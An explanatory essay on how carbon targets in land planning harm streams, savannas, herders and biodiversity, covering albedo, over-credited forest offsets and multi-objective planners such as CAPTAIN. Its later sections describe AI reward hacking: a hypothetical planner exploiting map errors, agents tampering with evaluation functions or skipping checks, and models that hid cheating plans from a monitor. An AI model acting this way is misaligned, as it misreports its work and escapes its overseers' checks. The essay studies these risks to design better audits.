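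The choice of species to monitor can also hide damage. *Fire facilitates ground layer plant diversity in a Miombo ecosystem* (2024) examines the effects of different burning patterns in miombo, a type of African woodland. Fire had much less effect on the mix of tree species than on the small plants beneath them. The researchers found a rich ground flora that persists because of fire and seasonal drought, and they conclude that excluding fire over wide areas would reduce plant diversity. Carbon schemes that manage fire generally rely on models of the trees. If a manager suppressed fires to store more carbon and then surveyed only the trees, the survey could miss the loss of ground plants.

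### Water

Trees usually return more water to the air than grass or crops. Their leaves catch rain, some of which evaporates before it reaches the ground, and their roots can draw on deeper water. This leaves less water for streams. In the invented district, the herders' animals might lose their water supply even if no trees were planted on their pasture.

Jackson, Jobbágy and colleagues (2005), in *Trading Water for Carbon with Biological Carbon Sequestration*, combined 504 yearly observations from river catchments where people had planted trees on grassland, shrubland or cropland. Streamflow fell by 38 per cent on average, and by 52 per cent in plantations between 10 and 20 years old. Thirteen per cent of the streams dried up completely for at least a year. This was more likely in drier regions, and more likely under eucalypts than under pines.

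A later synthesis found a somewhat smaller loss but confirmed that it lasts. *Partial river flow recovery with forest age is rare in the decades following establishment* (Bentley and Coomes, 2020) covers 43 catchment experiments from 13 countries, chosen because they could separate the effect of ageing trees from changes in the weather. In each experiment, researchers compared the river with a similar unforested catchment or with its own earlier flow. Rivers carried 23 per cent less water 5 years after planting and 38 per cent less after 25 years. Flow recovered in only nine of the catchments, and only partly, although some hydrologists had expected it to recover as forests matured and used less water. Fourteen of the experiments had appeared in an earlier review by members of Jackson's team, so the two syntheses are not fully independent.

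Plantations can also make water undrinkable. In the Argentine Pampas, a shallow layer of fresh groundwater that supplies drinking water lies on top of salty water. Jackson and colleagues sampled wells and boreholes inside and outside a eucalypt plantation at Castelli. The electrical conductivity of the groundwater, a measure of its salt content, was 15 times higher under the trees. Tree roots take up water but leave much of the salt behind, and salty water rises from below. In 17 comparisons across the Pampas, salinity rose about tenfold in medium-textured soils, but in sandy soils the rain washed the salt away.

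In south-western Australia, however, trees' water use is beneficial. Farmers there had replaced woodland with crops that used less water, which allowed salty groundwater to rise and damage 4.4 million hectares. Planting trees stores carbon and also reduces the salt problem by lowering the water table. A planner with a fixed penalty for trees' water use would wrongly treat that use as harmful in this region.

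Catchment experiments also don't measure any rain that forests create elsewhere. Kan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Latitudinal divergence in runoff responses to global forestation due to forest-atmosphere feedbacks*, simulated a world with trees wherever the land could support them. The trees added moisture to the air and changed its circulation, so rainfall over land rose by 4.2 per cent and total runoff rose by 2.8 per cent. Runoff generally increased in the tropics and decreased in the far north. Average soil moisture still fell, and nobody has attempted planting on this scale. For a single project, the catchment results are the better guide, because much of the extra moisture will fall as rain in other catchments.

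### Warming from darker land

A carbon target doesn't account for streams and savannas, and planting trees to meet it can also undermine its purpose, which is to limit warming. Forests are usually darker than the grassland, crops or snow they replace, so they have a lower albedo, meaning that they reflect a smaller share of sunlight and turn more of it into heat. Even if a project measures its carbon perfectly, its effect on the climate may be smaller than expected from the amount of carbon it stores. This differs from over-crediting, in which a project reports more carbon than it has stored.

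Riley, Cook-Patton and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for albedo in carbon market protocols*, estimated how much changes in albedo would offset the carbon benefit of 172 tree-planting and revegetation projects that sell carbon credits. They matched each project's location to a global map of this offset. The median offset was 18 per cent. A quarter of the projects were in places where the change in albedo would cancel at least half of the carbon benefit, and 12 per cent were in places where it would cancel all of it. In 9 per cent of the projects, the new vegetation would be brighter than the old and would add to the cooling. None of the five standards under which the projects sold their credits took albedo into account.

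The 21 projects whose whole benefit would disappear were expected to supply a disproportionate 30 per cent of all the credits. Riley and colleagues calculated that excluding those projects and discounting the rest for lost albedo would reduce the total from 795 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to 425 million. Their figures come from maps that assume the most likely change in vegetation at each place, and nobody measured the sunlight at the projects. The figures also omit effects such as evaporation and clouds, most of which Riley and colleagues expect to add to the cooling.

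*Accounting for albedo change to identify climate-positive tree cover restoration* (2024), which produced the maps, found that estimates of the global benefit based on carbon alone could be up to 81 per cent too high. *Mapping where tree planting has the greatest climate benefit*, the researchers' summary for Carbon Brief, gives a range of 20 to 81 per cent. The albedo offset is especially large in dry regions and the far north, but the study found places in every major type of ecosystem where new trees would still cool the planet.

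Estimates for existing forests vary just as widely. In the Taiga Plains of northern Canada, heat absorbed by dark spruce can offset 6 to 20 per cent of the reported carbon gain, according to *From Carbon Accounting to Net Cooling* (2026), a brief from the United Nations University institute UNU-INWEH. The US Forest Service (2025) estimates that the offset across the United States is about half the benefit of the carbon that forests store. These figures describe existing forests, so they do not show how a new plantation would affect a particular field.

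Evidence on albedo is scarcest in the tropics, where many people expect planting to do the most good. Stephan, Schulte and Fuss (2026), in *What do we know about the albedo effect of afforestation and reforestation?*, reviewed 55 studies and found that new forest reduced albedo in almost every case. Of the measurements and model results they could assign to a climate zone, only two came from the tropics. They caution against drawing a general conclusion about temperature, and point out that albedo stays fairly stable once a forest has matured, while the trees continue to store carbon. At some sites, a forest may therefore warm the planet at first and cool it later, so it would look worse over a short planning period than over a long one.

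Correcting for albedo would make carbon credits more accurate, but it would not always change the plan. In the invented district, an 18 per cent deduction would cut the yearly gain from planting a hectare of grassland from 9 tonnes to about 7.4, and the system would still plant all the grassland.

### Land and livelihoods

A landowner who plants trees for a payment usually expects to benefit, but other people may have depended on the land as it was. In the Chilean simulations, the subsidy caused the loss of 20,800 hectares of farmland. Heilmayr and his colleagues assumed that a single owner controls each plot and chooses its most profitable use. Their model has no tenants, farm workers or neighbours who graze animals there by custom, so it cannot estimate what any of them lost. The law also guaranteed that the state would never expropriate land once its owner had planted trees on it. Planting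 therefore made an owner's hold on the land more secure, whether or not it stored more carbon.

High carbon prices could affect much larger areas of land. Using an economic model of American farming and forestry, Jackson and colleagues estimated that a payment of $100 per tonne of carbon would initially lead owners to move 72 million hectares of unirrigated cropland and pasture into forestry, an area slightly larger than Texas. *Wilder rangelands as a natural climate opportunity* (2024) argues that climate strategies based on large plantations reduce farmland and make life harder for communities that live off local resources. This general claim may not hold where local people own the trees or receive the income.

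Satellite maps can show that pasture has become plantation, but not whether the herders sold their rights willingly, accepted compensation or left under threat. To establish whether a project evicted anyone, an investigator needs land records, testimony from the people who left, and responses from the project and the government. An AI planner that received only land-cover maps would treat all these cases the same.

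### Plans for carbon removal across the world

Global climate plans would repeat these choices over far larger areas. Researchers use computer models to find low-cost ways to limit global warming, and most of the scenarios rely on new forests and energy crops. Power plants would burn the crops and store the carbon dioxide underground. Earlier scenarios did not account for biodiversity. The models are not AI systems and do not control any land, but they show directly where software places trees when its objective is cheap carbon removal and does not include wildlife.

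*Biodiversity implications of land-intensive carbon dioxide removal* (Prütz, Rogelj and colleagues, 2026) compared the land that such models selected with places important for about 135,000 species of plants, animals and fungi. It focused on climate refugia, areas where the climate would still suit at least 75 per cent of the original species after a given amount of warming. Scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C used up to 13 per cent of the remaining refugia for carbon removal, compared with up to 9 per cent in scenarios for 2°C and below 6 per cent under current policies. New forest accounted for most of the overlap.

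Restoring a forest might improve a refuge, so an overlap is not always a loss. But many of the places where at least two models put new forest were probably unsuitable. Prütz and colleagues rule out natural grasslands and savannas, among other kinds of land, for forests. The burden also fell more heavily on mostly poorer countries, where the models assigned up to 15 per cent of remaining refugia to new forest, compared with about 7 per cent in richer ones.

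Removing carbon also protects species by limiting warming. Prütz and colleagues estimate that it could prevent up to about a quarter of the long-term loss of refugia that warming would otherwise cause. To compare this benefit with the harm from land use, they assumed the worst case, in which carbon removal destroys every refuge it uses. The benefit still tended to be larger, but the result was very uncertain. In many scenarios the temperature rises above the limit before removal brings it down, and the highest estimates depend on refugia recovering afterwards. If they do not, the benefit shrinks and may become a net harm.

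A blanket ban on using important sites would therefore harm wildlife as well as the climate if it reduced carbon removal. Prütz and colleagues found that closing today's biodiversity hotspots to new forests and energy crops would rule out more than half of the land selected for them by 2050 in their main 2°C scenario. The models could select more expensive land or use other removal methods. They could also distinguish between planting on savanna and restoring cleared forest.

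### Where carbon and wildlife gain together

Prütz and colleagues conclude that restoring former forest land with a diverse mix of locally adapted trees can extend and connect habitats while absorbing carbon. Natural ecosystems also hold their carbon more securely as the climate changes than fast-growing plantations of a single species do. *Rewilding abandoned farmland has greater sustainability benefits than afforestation* argues that natural ecosystems left to recover on such land should eventually store as much carbon as the site allows, in soil as well as wood, and are much better for wildlife than plantations. However, a fast-growing plantation may earn more if a funder pays for carbon gained in the first twenty years.

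Corey Bradshaw and other Australian researchers were also fairly hopeful after reviewing a wider set of carbon measures. They considered six ways a price on carbon could change land management, including planting, fire management, farming practices and the control of feral animals. According to TERN, the Australian research network whose synthesis centre convened the group, most of the activities would probably help native species, though the review also identified several possible bio-perversities. In *In the new carbon economy, researchers examine biodiversity vs. bio-'perversity'* (2013), Bradshaw summed up the conclusion as "cautious optimism". The review was an expert forecast, made before anyone could observe the results.

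*Identifying hotspots for ecosystem restoration across heterogeneous tropical savannah-dominated regions* estimates which natural vegetation would suit each area of pasture in the Brazilian Cerrado, a savanna region with an exceptional number of plant species. Restored savanna would gain an average of about 58 tonnes of plant matter per hectare and restored woodland or forest about 130, both with wide margins of error. The largest gains in plant species would come from savanna and grassland in the centre and south-east, and from woodland and forest in the west and north-west. Restoring a mixture of these vegetation types could therefore increase both carbon and biodiversity. A planner with carbon as its only objective would choose forest wherever trees could grow, including on pasture where savanna would bring back more species.

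## When the measurement improves and the environment does not

The plantations that dried up streams and replaced savannas usually did store carbon, but they harmed things the target left out. A carbon target can also fail to increase stored carbon, when the recorded tonnes go up but the carbon in the landscape does not. The best-documented cases come from carbon credits, because the number of credits depends partly on a quantity that nobody can measure.

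### How to calculate a carbon credit

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. A company that buys the credit as an "offset" can count it against a tonne of its own emissions. For a forest project, the calculation is roughly

credits = (measured stock − baseline stock) × (1 − leakage) × (1 − buffer)

The measured stock is the carbon in the trees, which surveyors can estimate from field plots. The baseline is the stock the forest would have held without the project. Credits should go only to gains above the baseline, a requirement known as additionality. Leakage is damage that a project pushes elsewhere, for example when a sawmill that can no longer buy logs from a protected forest buys them from another. The buffer is a share of the credits that the owner puts into a common reserve instead of selling. The reserve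 covers reversals, which are later losses of stored carbon through fire, disease or drought.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) runs one of the largest forest offset programmes. *California's Compliance Offset Program* (CARB, 2021) gives a leakage factor of 20 per cent and a typical buffer contribution of 17 to 19 per cent. Owners must also accept a deduction for statistical uncertainty, monitor the carbon for at least 100 years and pay for independent verification.

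Suppose the 300 hectares of natural forest in the invented district hold 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, with no growth. With deductions fixed at 20 per cent for leakage and 18 per cent for the buffer, the number of credits depends entirely on the baseline.

| What the owner would have done without the project | Baseline (tonnes per hectare) | Benefit before deductions (tonnes) | Credits for sale |
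|---|---|---|---|
| Left the forest alone | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Thinned it lightly | 380 | 6,000 | 3,936 |
| Logged it heavily | 300 | 30,000 | 19,680 |

The forest is the same in every row. An owner who had no plans to log, but persuades the certifier otherwise, receives 19,680 credits without storing any extra carbon. If factories use those credits to cover emissions they would otherwise have had to cut, the atmosphere ends up with more carbon dioxide than it would have without the project. California's official advisory committee on its carbon market, IEMAC (2022), makes the same point about any conventional offset programme that issues more credits than its benefits warrant.

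The deductions do not solve this, because they take the same percentage from a true claim as from a false one. If the owner would have thinned the forest lightly but claims they would have logged it heavily, the project receives five times too many credits both before and after the deductions.

### Forests that were supposedly about to disappear

REDD+ projects earn credits by protecting tropical forest that people would otherwise have cleared or degraded. Early projects predicted in advance how much deforestation would occur without them, often by extending past trends, and usually kept that baseline for ten years. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, compared these predictions with what happened on similar unprotected land. For each of 26 project sites in six countries, they combined several unprotected areas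 into a "synthetic control" whose deforestation had tracked the site's before the project started. Any later gap in deforestation between the site and its control is an estimate of the project's effect.

Only six sites showed evidence of less deforestation than their controls. Eighteen projects published enough information to compare credits. These projects had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but West and colleagues estimated that 5.5 million, about 6 per cent, would represent real reductions. The researchers suggest that fixed baselines missed later changes, and that some developers honestly misjudged the threat while others may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits. Their data cannot show which developers inflated their baselines.

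In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them work for a company that maps forests, and one sat on an advisory group of Verra, the largest certifier of carbon credits. They objected that many of the study's comparison areas were poor matches for the projects. For example, three of the four comparison areas for a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo were mostly savanna.

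Their other main objection concerns the satellite map. If it detects a share R_d of true deforestation and wrongly marks a share R_f of intact forest as cleared, then

recorded difference = true difference × (R_d − R_f)

In some drier African forests, Mitchard and colleagues put R_d at 0.19 and R_f at 0.08, so a project that stopped all deforestation would appear to have stopped only 11 per cent of it. In wet tropical forest the figures are 0.83 and 0.002, and the map would miss only about 17 per cent of the benefit. They also found two calculation errors, one of which was comparing the results with forecast credits instead of the smaller number issued. Correcting both raises the share of real credits only from 6.1 per cent to 9.8 per cent, so the larger uncertainty comes from the map and the controls.

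Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, tested some of these objections by combining six evaluations of 44 projects. The projects look better than in West's study, since 36 of them reduced deforestation, though often by amounts too small to be statistically certain. Three projects claimed less than they achieved, but together the 44 claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 26.5. A few very large projects account for much of this excess, and the ratio is about 4 without the nine that issued the most credits.

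Swinfield and colleagues also compared the projects' own maps of their land with an independent European one. The European map showed more deforestation, a median of 0.26 per cent a year compared with 0.17 per cent on the projects' maps, although the difference disappeared under another definition of forest. This counters the general complaint that independent maps miss deforestation, but it does not fully support West's figures, which came from a different map.

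The comparison areas developers chose were easier to reach and less forested than the projects, so they probably faced more pressure from loggers and farmers. Swinfield and colleagues attribute most of the remaining excess to the models that developers used to predict deforestation. Developers could choose among several approved methods, and both they and the certifiers earned more when a method produced more credits. The estimate of how much each cause contributed comes from only 17 projects and is very uncertain.

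Developers also reply that outsiders overlook local threats such as insecure land ownership. If projects go to places under unusual threat, a comparison with calmer places will underestimate their effect. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong an overlooked factor would have to be to explain the excess claims. Their sample of 23 projects together claimed 3.9 times too much, though five had claimed less than the researchers' estimate. A hidden factor as influential as ease of access, the strongest one they measured, would explain the claims of five more. One three times as influential would still leave six unexplained. The two 2026 studies share researchers and data, so they are not independent confirmations, but the objection now holds only if there is a very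 powerful local threat that nobody has identified.

### California's regional averages

California limits what owners can claim. Most of its forest credits are "upfront" credits, which owners receive at the start for carbon already in their trees. An owner predicts how logging would change the forest over 100 years. The average carbon stock in that prediction is the project's baseline, and it cannot fall below a regional average for similar forest. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, found that 89 per cent of projects had set their baseline within 5 per cent of this floor. The number of credits a project received therefore depended more on the regional average than on the owner's particular plans.

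In the Southern Cascades, the rules group wet forests near the coast with drier ones inland. The regional average for mixed conifers is 121.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, but the average in the wettest part is 150.5. An ordinary forest in the wettest part can therefore earn credits for about 29 tonnes per acre because of its location, and Badgley and colleagues found that projects clustered there. A project in New Mexico benefited from another error. The rules then in force let its owners compare a forest of mainly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine with a woodland category whose official average was zero, and they received 4.4 million upfront credits.

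Badgley and colleagues compared each project with government survey plots containing a similar mix of species. They estimated that 30 million of the 102.1 million credits they examined, or 29 per cent, were unjustified, with an uncertainty range of 20 to 38 per cent. A minority of projects had received too few credits. A forest could qualify because the regional average was wrong for it, even if its owners reported accurately on their trees.

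CARB replies that the study tested only one part of the rules, ignored the legal and financial limits on logging, and relied on fewer survey plots. The Pacific Forest Trust's *“Massive Over-Crediting” of California's forest offsets* (2021) defends the regional average on the grounds that it stops owners from claiming they would have logged their land below the level of their neighbours' forests. The average does guard against the most extravagant claims, but it works badly if the neighbours' land grows different trees. Baselines cluster at the floor, which suggests that the legal and financial limits seldom made much difference.

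Coffield, Vo and Wang (2022), in *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits*, used satellite records to study 37 forest offset sites in California. As the researchers explain in ScienceAlert, carbon at these sites rose no faster than in other areas, and timber companies logged no less than before. This supports the suspicion that many owners were paid for doing what they would have done anyway.

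People also dispute the deductions. *The California Air Resources Board’s US Forest offset protocol underestimates leakage* estimates that the programme's treatment of leakage makes 82 per cent of the credits from 36 projects doubtful. This figure overlaps with Badgley's to an unknown extent, so adding the two could count some credits twice. CARB reported in 2021 that the buffer had received 30.8 million credits and lost 1.1 million to two fires, but *California’s forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* concludes that the buffer is much too small for the risks it covers. The Climate Trust's *CARB forest offset crediting is conservative* (2022) reports the opposite view from a CARB workshop, that projects probably contribute more credits than needed to cover wildfire.

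### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Verra questioned the methods of West's study but accepted that there was room for improvement, according to Third World Network, an advocacy organisation. In November 2023, Verra published new rules for REDD+ that put it in charge of setting baselines. According to Swinfield and colleagues, these rules, called VM0048, and a similar standard, ART TREES, replace the older methods. Analysts with no financial stake in the credits now calculate average deforestation across a whole country or province over five or six years, and that average becomes the prediction.

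This removes the developer's freedom to choose a convenient comparison area, but it still assumes that the future will resemble the past. In places without projects, actual deforestation has differed from such predictions by as much as 100 per cent. A government could join when it expected deforestation to fall, or landowners could clear more forest beforehand to raise the average. VM0048 also lets individual projects inside a province use predictive maps to set their own baselines. Swinfield and colleagues would prefer to calculate the baseline afterwards, from what happened on matched land, and say that standards for tree planting and forest management are beginning to do this.

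California has moved more slowly. CARB's board approved changes to the wider carbon market in May 2026 (CARB, *Submission of Proposed Cap-and-Invest Regulation Amendments*, 2026). VERA, an association of offset developers (not the certifier Verra), notes that these changes do not alter the offset protocols and that state law requires CARB to update all of the protocols by January 2029.

### What an optimiser could exploit in a carbon map

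Nobody appears to have documented an AI planner exploiting a carbon map, so this example is based on how the maps work. Suppose a machine-learning model estimates the carbon on 1,000 plots from satellite images. Every plot actually holds 100 tonnes, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes. The average error is zero, so the model would pass an ordinary accuracy test. If a planner chooses the ten plots with the highest estimates, those estimates will average about 153 tonnes. About a third of the carbon the planner reports does not exist, because it has selected the plots the model overestimated most.

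This effect requires no intention to deceive. The clustering of Californian projects in the wettest part of a region is a human version of it, except that the error was in the baseline. A stronger planner could worsen the effect by searching more plots. With learned models, it might also find vegetation that looks rich in carbon from above, such as a dense shrub, and plant that instead of trees.

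A planner could also gain from losses that the map does not detect. With the error rates that Mitchard and colleagues give for dry African forest, clearing 100 hectares would add only about 11 hectares to the recorded loss, because the map would detect 19 of them but would have wrongly marked 8 as cleared even if the trees had stayed. A planner that had to supply some timber and minimise recorded deforestation would learn to cut in such places, or in patches too small for the satellite to distinguish. Swinfield and colleagues point out that maps comparing only two dates can also miss trees that disappear and grow back in between.

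Losses can also occur outside the project's boundary. If the planner moves the herders' animals out of the district and their new pasture replaces forest, the district's carbon figure does not change. When the baseline comes from comparison land, losing a hectare of forest there improves the project's score as much as saving one inside the project. West and colleagues warn that people could deliberately degrade comparison areas for this reason.

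### AI agents that cheat on tasks

Reward hacking by AI systems is well documented, though mostly in games and software. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an early example, in which a reinforcement learning agent was trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players scored by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there instead of finishing. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

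Current agents can write code and use other software, which gives them more ways to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with realistic shortcuts. An agent could skip a check, infer the answer from information stored near the task, or tamper with the functions that evaluate its work. An agent preparing a carbon report might have similar opportunities to omit a field survey, copy last year's figure or edit the formula that converts tree diameters to tonnes.

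Models differ widely in how often they take such shortcuts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from 25 scenarios in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a comparison published by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. An agency's choice of model could therefore matter as much as its choice of objective.

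These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and nobody knows how well they predict behaviour in environmental work. If the lowest rate did carry over, about 8 in every 1,000 carbon reports would still involve cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that reads the agents' records may miss some cases. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents told not to cheat sometimes cheat anyway, while mentioning the instruction in their reasoning.

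### Independent checks

A planner should not be able to alter the data or code that measure its success, and the people who measure it should not be paid more for higher results. Verra's use of outside analysts is a step in this direction. But a second measurement helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Two satellite models trained on data from the same field plots may both misclassify dense shrubs as forest, and their agreement would then give false confidence.

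Field plots that were not used to build the model are a better test, provided that surveyors sample the land the planner selected. In the example of the 1,000 plots, a random survey across all the land would find an average of 100 tonnes and confirm that the map was accurate overall. Only a survey of the ten plots the planner chose would reveal that they averaged 100 tonnes, not 153. Surveyors therefore have to draw a fresh sample from the selected land after the planner has committed to its choice. If they return to the same plots every year, a manager who learns the locations can look after those trees and neglect the rest.

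Unpredictable audits can also discourage cheating. If inspectors check each plot with probability q, the chance that they miss all k falsified plots is (1 − q)ᵏ. If q is 5 per cent, an owner who falsifies 20 plots escapes about 36 per cent of the time, but one who falsifies a single plot escapes 95 per cent of the time. The fine has to exceed 19 times the gain to make falsifying that single plot unprofitable, and a small landowner may be unable to pay that much. More inspections would allow a smaller fine, but New Forests, a company in the offset business, told CARB in 2026 that a shortage of verifiers was already a serious constraint.

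Applying the fine to an AI system as a negative reward may also teach it to hide its misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that wrote out their plans to cheat in reasoning that a second model could read. When OpenAI penalised these plans during training, the models learned to hide their intentions, and most of the misbehaviour continued. Some audit results should therefore stay out of the reward and go only to the people who decide whether to keep using the system. Even then, if those people keep adjusting the system until it passes, they may select a version that happens to suit the audit.

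An audit of the trees cannot verify the baseline, because nobody can inspect the forest that would have existed without the project. California's verifiers could measure every trunk in the New Mexico project correctly and still approve credits calculated against a baseline of zero. A lottery among landowners who apply for payment would provide a fairer comparison, since chance would decide who received it, and Swinfield and colleagues note that random enrolment avoids systematic bias in the newer REDD+ schemes. But if loggers moved from the winners' land to the losers' land, the comparison forests would deteriorate and the projects would appear more successful than they were.

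## Adding other objectives through weights and limits

An objective that measures only carbon, however accurately, does not protect streams, savannas or herders. The obvious fix is to add other things people want to the objective. A designer can give each good a weight, set a limit that no plan may break, or rank the goods by priority. These methods can produce very different landscapes, even when applied to the same two goods.

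### Combining carbon and biodiversity in the district

In the 1,000-hectare district, let C be the yearly carbon gain in tonnes and B the biodiversity score. A weighted sum tells the system to

maximise C + wB

where the weight w is the number of tonnes of carbon that one biodiversity point is worth. A hectare of plantation then scores 10 + 0.1w, a hectare of natural forest 6 + 0.9w, and a hectare of grassland 1 + 0.6w. Plantation scores highest if w is below 5 and natural forest if it is above 5. At exactly 5 they tie, and any mixture of the two is as good as any other. A manager who raises the weight from 4.9 to 5.1 therefore gets a completely different district.

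The plan flips all at once because every hectare of a given land cover is identical and the hundredth is worth as much as the first. In a real landscape, the carbon lost per unit of biodiversity gained varies from field to field, so raising the weight would change the plan a few fields at a time.

A constraint settles the level of the second good in advance:

maximise C, subject to B ≥ b

With a floor of 500 points, the best plan has 500 hectares of plantation and 500 of natural forest, and gains 8,000 tonnes of carbon a year. To raise the score by one more point, the system has to replace 1.25 hectares of plantation with natural forest, which gains 4 tonnes less per hectare. Each further point therefore reduces the yearly gain by 5 tonnes. Economists call this the shadow price of the constraint, meaning the amount of the objective lost per unit when the limit is tightened slightly. It turns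 the limit back into an exchange rate that people can discuss. If they would gladly give up 8 tonnes for a point, the floor is too low.

A ranked list, or lexicographic ordering, puts one good entirely ahead of the other. If B* is the highest biodiversity score that any plan can reach, the instruction is to

maximise C among the plans with B = B*

If biodiversity comes first, only natural forest across the whole district reaches the maximum of 900 points, so carbon has no influence on the plan, and biodiversity likewise has no influence if carbon comes first. The second priority only matters when several plans tie on the first, and exact ties are rare. A designer can loosen the ranking by accepting any plan within, say, 10 per cent of the best result on the first priority.

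| Instruction to the system | Plantation (hectares) | Natural forest (hectares) | Carbon gain (tonnes a year) | Biodiversity points | Grassland (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w below 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, w above 5 | 0 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Floor of 500 points | 500 | 500 | 8,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Floor of 690 points | 262.5 | 737.5 | 7,050 | 690 | 0 |
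| Carbon first, then biodiversity | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Biodiversity first, then carbon | 0 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Carbon within 10 per cent of its maximum, then biodiversity | 750 | 250 | 9,000 | 300 | 0 |

The herders lose all their land in every row. Natural forest gains more carbon than grassland and scores more biodiversity points, so neither a positive weight on biodiversity nor a biodiversity floor will make the system keep any pasture. A limit that reserves land for grazing would, but nobody has yet included the herders' needs in the specification.

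With the floor set at 690 points, today's score, all the grassland and the species that live only there still disappear, though a manager might expect that floor to keep wildlife roughly as it is. The score stays the same because it adds all the points together, so gains from forest species offset the losses.

### CAPTAIN and the effect of a modest weight

CAPTAIN, the conservation planner that its developers have applied to Madagascar and New Zealand, uses a weighted sum on a much larger scale. It divides a map into cells, and in the version for ecological restoration, a small neural network takes 16 facts about each cell as input, including human disturbance, the cost of restoration, the carbon the cell could regain and the threatened species in it. Some of these facts concern species that do not yet live in any restored cell, which helps the planner avoid repeatedly restoring the same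 kind of habitat.

The network scores each cell, and CAPTAIN restores the cells with the highest scores. Over the next simulation step, populations grow, spread seed to other cells and lose individuals wherever people disturb the land. The software trains the network by randomly changing its parameters, running several simulated worlds in parallel, and shifting the parameters towards the versions that produced more reward.

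Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, compared an earlier version of CAPTAIN with Marxan, the most widely used program for choosing protected areas. Marxan normally looks for the cheapest set of areas that meets a target, such as protecting 10 per cent of every species' range. CAPTAIN swaps the objective and the constraint by minimising species loss within a fixed budget. The researchers gave Marxan a budget limit too.

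When both programs spent the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64 per cent of 250 simulations, with an average improvement of 9.2 per cent in preventing species loss. When both added one area at a time and CAPTAIN could observe the species again at each step, it did better in 77.2 per cent of simulations and reduced losses by an average of 18.5 per cent.

One test used real data for 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, with a budget that could protect at most 10 per cent of the land. CAPTAIN protected at least a tenth of every species' range in 68 per cent of its runs, while Marxan did so in no more than 2 per cent. However, Marxan's standard method does not work to a fixed budget, and CAPTAIN's own developers ran the comparison.

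In the same study, the amount of land protected proved a bad proxy target. When Silvestro and colleagues rewarded CAPTAIN for the area it protected, it bought the cheapest cells. It protected 27.6 per cent more cells than a random choice would have, but lost 13.6 per cent more species. Governments often state their conservation goals as a percentage of land, and a planner that took such a goal literally could lose more species than one that chose land at random.

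For the restoration version, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, used a reward of the form

a × carbon + b × biodiversity + 0.5 × budget

where a and b add up to 0.5. The carbon score is the share of the landscape's lost carbon that restoration puts back. The biodiversity score depends on how much of each species' population lives in restored cells, with more weight on threatened species. The budget score falls as the cost rises. The researchers trained five planners, from one that ignored biodiversity (a = 0.5, b = 0) to one that ignored carbon (a = 0, b = 0.5), and ran each on 100 simulated landscapes with 500 species. Every planner had to restore the same area, about 30 per cent of the land.

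The carbon-only planner gained an average of 24 per cent in carbon and lowered the extinction risk of 30 per cent of the species. The biodiversity-only planner gained about 11 per cent in carbon. But all four planners that gave biodiversity any weight lowered the extinction risk of 71 to 76 per cent of the species. One of these, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, gained only about 10 per cent less carbon per unit of money spent than the carbon-only planner.

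Silvestro and colleagues then tried three of the planners on the Atlantic Forest of South America, with data on about 3,800 tree and shrub species, about 420 of which were endangered or critically endangered. The ranges in the table come from 30 runs with different guesses for missing data.

| Weights (carbon, biodiversity) | Carbon gain (tonnes per hectare) | Species left entirely outside restored areas | Species still endangered or critically endangered |
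|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0 | 69.3–70.0 | 42–55 | 15–38 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 54.3–58.8 | 3–16 | 0–4 |
| 0, 0.5 | 30.1–36.9 | 2–8 | 0–1 |

Equal weights reduced the carbon gain by about 18 per cent, while the carbon-only planner left about seven times as many species without any restored habitat. A likely reason is that many cells offer similar amounts of carbon, so a small weight on biodiversity is enough to make the planner choose the ones that threatened species need. Only 63 per cent of the carbon-only planner's cells were also in the plan with equal weights.

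*Strategic approaches to restoring ecosystems can triple conservation gains and halve costs* (2019), an older study of the same region, used conventional optimisation and also found a good compromise. According to the study, this compromise would prevent 26 per cent of the extinctions expected from past habitat loss, absorb a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and cost $28 billion less than restoration without systematic planning.

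These favourable trade-offs concern where to restore natural vegetation. Plantations, which do the damage in the district, were not among CAPTAIN's options. The simulations also assume that disturbance stops as soon as the planner selects a cell, and that the landscape would not change without restoration. The Atlantic Forest figures rest partly on random values for each species' growth rate and sensitivity to disturbance. Four of the researchers founded the company that develops CAPTAIN. The finding that a small weight has a large effect is plausible for restoration, but a manager elsewhere would have to test it with local data.

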